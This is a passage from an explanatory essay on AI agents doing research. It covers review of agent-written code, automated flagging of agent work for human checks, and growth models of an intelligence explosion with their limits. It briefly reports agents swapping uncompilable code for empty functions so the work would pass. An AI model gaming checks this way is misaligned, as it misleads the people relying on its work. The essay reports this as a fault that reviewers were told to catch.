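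Automatic review catches some bugs but misses many. Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. In the Bun project, Sumner gave reviewing agents only the changed code and told them to assume it was wrong, so that they would not be swayed by the writer's reasoning. This prevents one source of shared error, but copies of the same model may still miss the same mistakes.

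At 500 lines an hour, reading a million lines would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year, so Sumner could not have read everything himself in the time. He read a sample alongside the original and checked that the reviewing agents caught real differences. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when agents were substituting empty functions for ones that would not compile, he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

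Sumner's approach relied on very thorough tests. Carlini also had good tests, but he warns that people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done. He worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. Checking a research result usually takes more than reading it, since a reviewer may have to repeat an experiment to find out whether a claim is true.

Supervising the agents can also create a queue for human attention. Raj reports that software at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer automatic check, and about 50 of these reach a person. This avoids the queue, but the company depends on the software to pick the right 50.

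## Growth models: what more AI researchers would add, and where the gain stops

AI agents can already produce code and proofs in enormous quantities, but nobody has measured how much sooner a result arrives when a million of them work on it instead of a thousand. Forecasters fill the gap with growth models. Most of them start from the idea production function, which economists fitted to the history of human research:

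Ȧ/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β).

Here λ is again the parallelisation exponent, and β measures fishing out. To apply the equation to AI, forecasters count the work of AI systems as part of research effort, S.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate how much research effort it would take to fit a normal century of technological progress into a decade. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues. With these values, 100 times the effort makes progress about 30 times as fast (100^0.75).

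Going ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75) = 21.5 times the effort, because researchers duplicate and obstruct each other's work. That is only enough at the start. Each further improvement is harder than the last, so effort has to keep growing. It normally grows by 4% a year in their model, and they let it grow ten times as fast, by 40%. After ten years, effort has reached

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

times its original level.

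This figure is somewhat too low. In a normal century, growth of 4% a year raises effort about 50-fold, but ten years of 40% growth raise it only 29-fold. Making the advances of the century's last year at ten times the speed would take 50 × 21.5, or nearly 1,100, times the original effort. The correction barely affects the argument, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more than either amount.

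Their projection starts when AI systems together do as much research as people do. They estimate that the amount of thinking AI can do is now growing about 25-fold a year. Larger and more efficient training accounts for a roughly tenfold increase, and more computing power for running the models multiplies that by 2.5. In their conservative scenario, power shortages stop training runs from getting any larger, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, it grows a hundred trillion-fold over the same period.

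These numbers depend on counting a model with ten times the effective training as ten times as many researchers. That conversion is a guess and could be wrong in either direction. Better training might produce a model that solves problems no number of weaker ones could, or one only slightly more useful in the laboratory.

The choice of λ matters less than one might expect. The table shows how much progress the conservative scenario produces in ten years for different values of λ, with β adjusted each time so that the equation fits the same history.

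| λ | β | Years of normal progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | about 320 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | about 280 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | about 220 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | about 60 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse give more than 300 years for the second row, slightly more than the equation gives when solved exactly. The first three rows are similar because fishing out, the tendency for new ideas to get harder to find, offsets most of the extra effort. Even with λ at 0.2, the average in Sequeira and Neves's review of past estimates, the decade would bring 60 years of progress. So if the equation holds for increases this large, it forecasts very rapid progress even if the estimate of λ is far off.

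There are reasons to expect a higher λ for AI than for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that copies of a model would avoid the fall in ability that Ekerdt and Wu found, and that this fall makes crowding look worse in the historical data. Salaries may also distort the data, because competition for staff pushes up pay when a field expands quickly. Spending then rises faster than the amount of research, which makes the return on effort look worse than it is. Adding AI copies would not push up pay in this way, although a rush to run more of them could raise the price of chips.

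The similarity of copies works in the other direction and would lower λ, unless developers find a way to make their models more varied.

### Copies against speed

The equation treats all research effort alike, but the duplication of work known as "stepping on toes" depends on how many researchers work at the same time. A researcher who works 30 times as fast doesn't duplicate other people's work 30 times as often, and can use each result before starting the next project.

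Suppose a developer has enough computing power to do the work of 900 human-speed researchers for every one there was before. It could run 900 copies at human speed, or 30 copies at 30 times human speed. With λ = 0.75, the 900 copies raise the pace of research by

900^0.75 ≈ 164,

while the 30 fast copies raise it by

30 × 30^0.75 ≈ 385.

The advantage of speed grows with crowding. If λ is 0.2, the 900 copies make research only about four times as fast, while the 30 fast ones make it 59 times as fast. If developers can trade copies for speed, which is impossible with human researchers, a low λ is a less serious obstacle to AI research than to human research.

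The same reasoning applies to AI tools that help human researchers. If a tool halves the time every project takes, the same number of people work twice as fast, and there are no additional researchers to duplicate their work. The pace therefore doubles whatever λ is. If λ = 0.2, a model that treated the tool as a doubling of the number of researchers would predict a gain of only 15%.

The figure of 385 depends on experiments speeding up along with thinking. If experiments instead take a tenth of each researcher's time and cannot go any faster, a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast works only 1/(0.1 + 0.9/30) = 7.7 times as fast overall.

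| λ | 900 copies at human speed | 30 fast copies, experiments also faster | 30 fast copies, experiments no faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 164 | 385 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 59 | 15 |

With λ = 0.75, the 900 slow copies do better once experiments take more than about 5% of a researcher's time, while with λ = 0.2 the fast copies stay ahead until experiments take about half of it. In a field such as pure mathematics, the fast copies would probably do better at either value. Where researchers spend most of their time waiting for results, a developer should usually prefer more copies, as long as it can equip all 900.

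### When AI researchers improve the software they run on

In the calculations so far, the number of AI researchers is an input. In Forethought's analysis of automated AI research, it depends on the research itself. If AI researchers develop more efficient AI software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. If this feedback outpaces fishing out, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

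In a simplified example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next takes six, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows toward a halt.

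If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and so on. The total never exceeds 8 months, however many doublings there are. But progress would slow once the software approached the physical limit of what the chips can do, though Forethought sees no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability.

Forethought defines the returns to software research, r, as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. At the dividing line, each doubling of software takes a doubling of the papers. In the two examples, r is about 0.6 and 1.7.

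Progress can be quick for a while even if it later fizzles out. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. Forethought compares this to the present yearly improvement of leading AI systems from all causes, including more hardware. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

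Those calculations leave out stepping on toes. In terms of the idea production function, r equals λ/β, the ratio that the historical record can reveal. Each doubling takes

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The exponent is negative whenever r is above 1, so for a given r, the value of λ cannot decide whether progress accelerates. It does affect how quickly. With r = 3 and a first doubling of 30 days, the whole series of doublings would take 81 days if λ is 1, about 102 days if it is 0.75, and 340 days if it is 0.2.

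λ also affects how long the first doubling takes, since that depends on what the initial flood of AI researchers achieves. Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guesses that full automation would bring this down to a month or two, a three- to sixfold gain in pace. If AI supplied 100 times the present effort, λ = 0.75 would instead imply a doubling every six days or so. Forethought's guess corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.25 to 0.4, which suggests that it allows for much larger losses at this stage than most growth models do.

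### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Forethought reports several such estimates by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in each field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
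| Amount of data needed to learn by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a way of finding the best allocation of resources | 1.1 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI, and its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 with most of the uncertainty included. Epoch's preliminary work on language models suggests a value at least as high.

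These estimates cover only efficiency. Software research also gives models new abilities, and methods such as better prompting add to the gains from better training. Forethought thinks each of these might double r, and its best guess is 1 to 4. It then lowers this to 0.5 to 2, because past improvements happened while computing power was growing rapidly, and in the scenario it stops growing.

The final range includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. Most of the adjustments are also judgements not based on measurements. Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is at least fairly likely if nobody intervenes, and even more likely if computing power keeps growing.

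### A ceiling on useful researchers

Everything so far assumes that λ stays the same however large the research workforce becomes. If so, a sudden ten-million-fold increase in effort would initially make progress 178,000 times as fast. Even after allowing for fishing out, a normal century of progress would take about 30 hours, which is less time than many individual experiments in that century took.

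Trammell objects to this extrapolation with the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds, before the factory made robots any faster. More engineers can shorten this work only if they have a way to divide it. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, would let them test many changes at once.

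He calls such means parallelisation technology. In his model, the amount of useful research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the technology needed to divide, coordinate and combine it:

useful effort = min(raw effort, what parallelisation technology can absorb).

If today's tools can support at most 100 times the present research effort, a thousandfold increase in effort would speed up research no more than a hundredfold increase.

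Trammell's own example of parallelisation technology is Anthropic's software for teams of agents. Shotgun sequencing and the proof checker Lean also count, since each let more of a project be done in parallel.

### Three ways the ceiling could move

Parallelisation technology improves too, so the effect of the ceiling depends on how fast it rises compared with the number of AI researchers. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the ceiling makes no difference and the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without limit, though less quickly. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

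Forethought's example of accelerating progress can illustrate all three. In it, each doubling of software efficiency took 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and the number of AI researchers doubled each time. Suppose there are already as many AI researchers as can usefully work at once, and that this ceiling rises by a fixed percentage with each doubling of efficiency.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Months for the first four doublings | Result |
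|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Acceleration without limit within 8 months |
| 67% | 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.5 | Acceleration without limit within 20 months |
| 50% | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | Steady exponential growth |
| 25% | 2.0, 2.4, 2.9, 3.5 | Growth slows down |

The last row goes beyond Trammell's three cases but follows from the same reasoning. If the ceiling rises more slowly than research gets harder, extra AI researchers cannot prevent a slowdown.

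In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out software progress accelerating without limit on fixed chips, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees it. The outcome also depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves, and nobody has good estimates of that. Trammell thinks that in the past it usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the bigger constraint. If so, the historical record comes from periods when the ceiling was not limiting progress, and we can learn little from it about where the ceiling is.

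Trammell argues that a developer could not escape a ceiling on AI research by using enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. A model with ten trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1, could take 2^(10 trillion) different forms. With today's technology, just storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in many times the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they need results from earlier ones to choose well.

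Trammell expects the ceiling to jump once, when AI takes over from human researchers, because AI workers may be much easier to coordinate than people. After that, raising the ceiling further is a research problem subject to the same limits as any other.

The software projects of 2026 suggest that the limit on useful parallel work can rise quickly. The better test for Carlini's compiler raised the number of agents that could work usefully from one to 16, and Cursor's system worked several times as fast after its agents had reorganised the browser into separate parts. Each improvement came within a single project. But Carlini had an established compiler to compare with, and people already understood the parts of a browser. Finding separate work for a million researchers in an unfamiliar field may be much harder than finding it for a few hundred programmers.

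The ceiling applies only to the gain from adding more researchers. Trammell notes that AI could also speed up research by getting better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill often called research taste. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to found a rival company, and some growth models suggest that this would help progress a great deal. Trammell's objection applies most strongly to forecasts that rely mainly on a growing population of AI researchers.

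### Ten million times the effort

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a gentler departure from the usual equation than a hard ceiling, an idea they credit to Trammell. Researchers presumably start by dividing up the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel. As more researchers join, the remaining tasks become harder and harder to do in parallel, until newcomers can do little except wait for experiments.

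To represent this, they make the rate of progress proportional to the logarithm of effort. They choose the units so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as with λ = 0.75. If effort rises x-fold, the pace then rises by a factor of

1 + 0.75 · ln(x).

| Increase in effort | Pace with λ = 0.75 throughout | Pace with the logarithmic formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
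| 10 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 178 times | 6.2 times |
| 10 million times | 178,000 times | 13 times |

The two formulas give similar answers for a doubling of effort but very different ones for the larger increases that AI might bring. Under the logarithmic formula, each doubling adds about half of today's pace. Reaching ten times today's pace therefore takes about 160,000 times the effort, compared with 21.5 times under the usual formula.

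MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote omits fishing out, and they accept that including it would mean their case for a century of progress in a decade was no longer clear. With fishing out added back and β still at 2.4, the logarithmic formula gives about 38 years of normal progress in a decade when effort grows fivefold a year, compared with about 280 under the usual formula. Thirty-eight years of progress in a decade would still be a dramatic change.

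The effect on the software feedback is larger still. Suppose r is 3 at the start, well inside the range where Forethought's model predicts an explosion. With the logarithmic formula, the pace of progress peaks at only about 1.5 times its initial level, when the software has become about 14 times as good, and then declines.

It is hard to say which formula is closer to the truth. The historical data cover a 23-fold rise in research effort since the 1930s, and over that range fishing out could easily hide the difference between the formulas. Both also have some theoretical support. The gain from extra searchers has no limit in a memoryless search but levels off if every search begins with a year of building equipment, and most fields contain some work of each kind. A formula that fits a tenfold increase is therefore very weak evidence about a ten million-fold one, and forecasts that depend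 on the larger figure deserve much less confidence.

### How far thinking can replace equipment

The ceiling in Trammell's model comes partly from experiments, which need chips, laboratories and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort into cognitive work, C, and physical inputs, P:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3.

The exponents come from American data in which pay accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. If P cannot grow, making research ten times as fast takes about 80 times the cognitive work instead of 21.5 times. To allow for this, they raise their estimate of the effort needed for a century of progress in a decade from about 1,000 times to 10,000 times. This is still far below what they expect AI to provide.

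But this formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. A laboratory with a single microscope could match one with a thousand if its researchers thought hard enough. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The formula above has σ = 1. If σ is below 1, extra thinking runs into a limit that no amount of it can overcome. When physical inputs have a share of 0.3 and stay fixed, research effort can rise by a factor of at most

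(1/0.3)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| σ | Largest possible increase in effort | Largest possible increase in pace (λ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 123 times | 37 times |
| 0.9 | 51,000 times | 3,400 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, unlimited numbers of AI researchers could not even triple the speed of research, but if σ is 0.9, the limit would hardly matter. This makes σ at least as important as λ for forecasting. Leading AI companies have mostly hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so we can again learn little from their records about what would happen if the number of researchers grew enormously and the number of chips did not.

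### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI researchers could get around a shortage of computing power. The most direct is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could experiment on such models. A fixed stock of chips would then support more experiments every year, and P would effectively grow.

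Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With abundant AI labour, a lab could plan each experiment more carefully, fix bugs before starting it, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Researchers could also focus on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and ways of organising agents.

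Forethought also gives an argument against its own conclusion. Some ideas may work only at an untried scale. In the past, growing computing power kept opening up new scales, each with its own easy discoveries. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have to keep working at the same scale and would soon run out of easy discoveries. The historical estimates of r would then be too optimistic for fixed hardware, and being able to run small experiments with less computing power would not entirely make up for it.

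MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology as a whole could advance by a century in a decade through progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology, even if medicine and particle physics stood still. They also expect simulations to replace many physical experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that determining these structures by experiment would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of work.

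AlphaFold is an impressive example of throughput. It removed a slow step from many projects, but not the slow steps that follow, such as testing a drug in people. It also needed decades of laboratory results to learn from, and researchers in a field without such records would have to produce them first.

In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge a weakness in the argument about averages. When one sector becomes much more productive, its goods get cheaper and it can shrink as a share of the economy, so its progress counts for less in the average. If computing became almost free while medicine stayed the same, people would spend a larger share of their money on medicine, and overall productivity would depend increasingly on medicine.

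### Waiting for experiments

Cheaper experiments still take time to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse, citing interviews with AI researchers, note that researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish. This is only weak evidence about how far AI could speed up research, because human researchers, who think slowly compared with AI, have little reason to design faster experiments. But it illustrates how experiment time could limit the gain from faster thinking. Suppose a researcher spends two days planning an experiment and interpreting the result, and the experiment runs for three. An AI that does the thinking 100 times as fast shortens the cycle from five days to just over three, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

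Training a new model takes much longer than most experiments. The main phase can occupy a large data centre for several months, and each generation of AI researchers may have to wait for it to finish before starting work. More copies of the current model don't shorten the wait. Forethought argues that developers could shorten it by using some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain for a better model.

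If every training run took a third as long as the one before, an endless series that began with a two-month run would take only three months. But the total is finite only if the runs shrink quickly enough. Runs of 2 months, then 1, then two-thirds of a month, then half, also approach zero, but their total grows without limit. Forethought therefore somewhat overstates its case when it suggests that each run need only be somewhat faster than the last. Its conclusion that training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent it holds only if efficiency keeps improving by a large factor between runs.

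Shorter training runs also involve a tradeoff, because efficiency gains used to shorten a run cannot also be used to make the model more capable. Developers could avoid some of this tradeoff by improving models without retraining them, as they already do with better tools and instructions. It is unclear how much progress this would allow, and the amount may differ between abilities.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

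The models above mostly assume that AI can do every part of research. While some tasks still need people, those people set a limit too. Tadepalli supposes that AI can do a share a of research tasks and that people, whose total labour is L, can do all of them. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ is again below 1 and now measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. The table shows this limit as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI.

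| Share of tasks AI can do | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

The first column is Amdahl's law, with the human tasks in place of the sequential part of a program. The limits in the other columns are higher because researchers can partly avoid the scarce tasks by doing more of the others. They are also higher than the comparable limits for equipment, because people whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining tasks, while chips that were already running experiments all day have no spare capacity.

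In Tadepalli's terms, greater efficiency brings research closer to this limit without changing it, while greater capability raises a and therefore the limit. With σ = 0.5, raising a from 90% to 99% of tasks multiplies the limit by 100. A hundred times as many copies of the old model would add almost nothing if computing power was already plentiful.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a model from similar quantities, in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He applies the model to fields as different as cancer treatment and software design, and uses it to work out what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, the extra progress a field would get from smarter AI.

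These returns can be small. Suppose AI does half the tasks in a field ten times as fast as people do, and every project needs all the tasks in order. Projects then go 1.8 times as fast. Making the AI a hundred times faster still raises this only to 2.0. If the AI stays at ten times human speed but can do 90% of the tasks, projects go 5.3 times as fast. Such a field would gain more from an AI that could run its laboratory equipment than from one that did its current tasks much faster.
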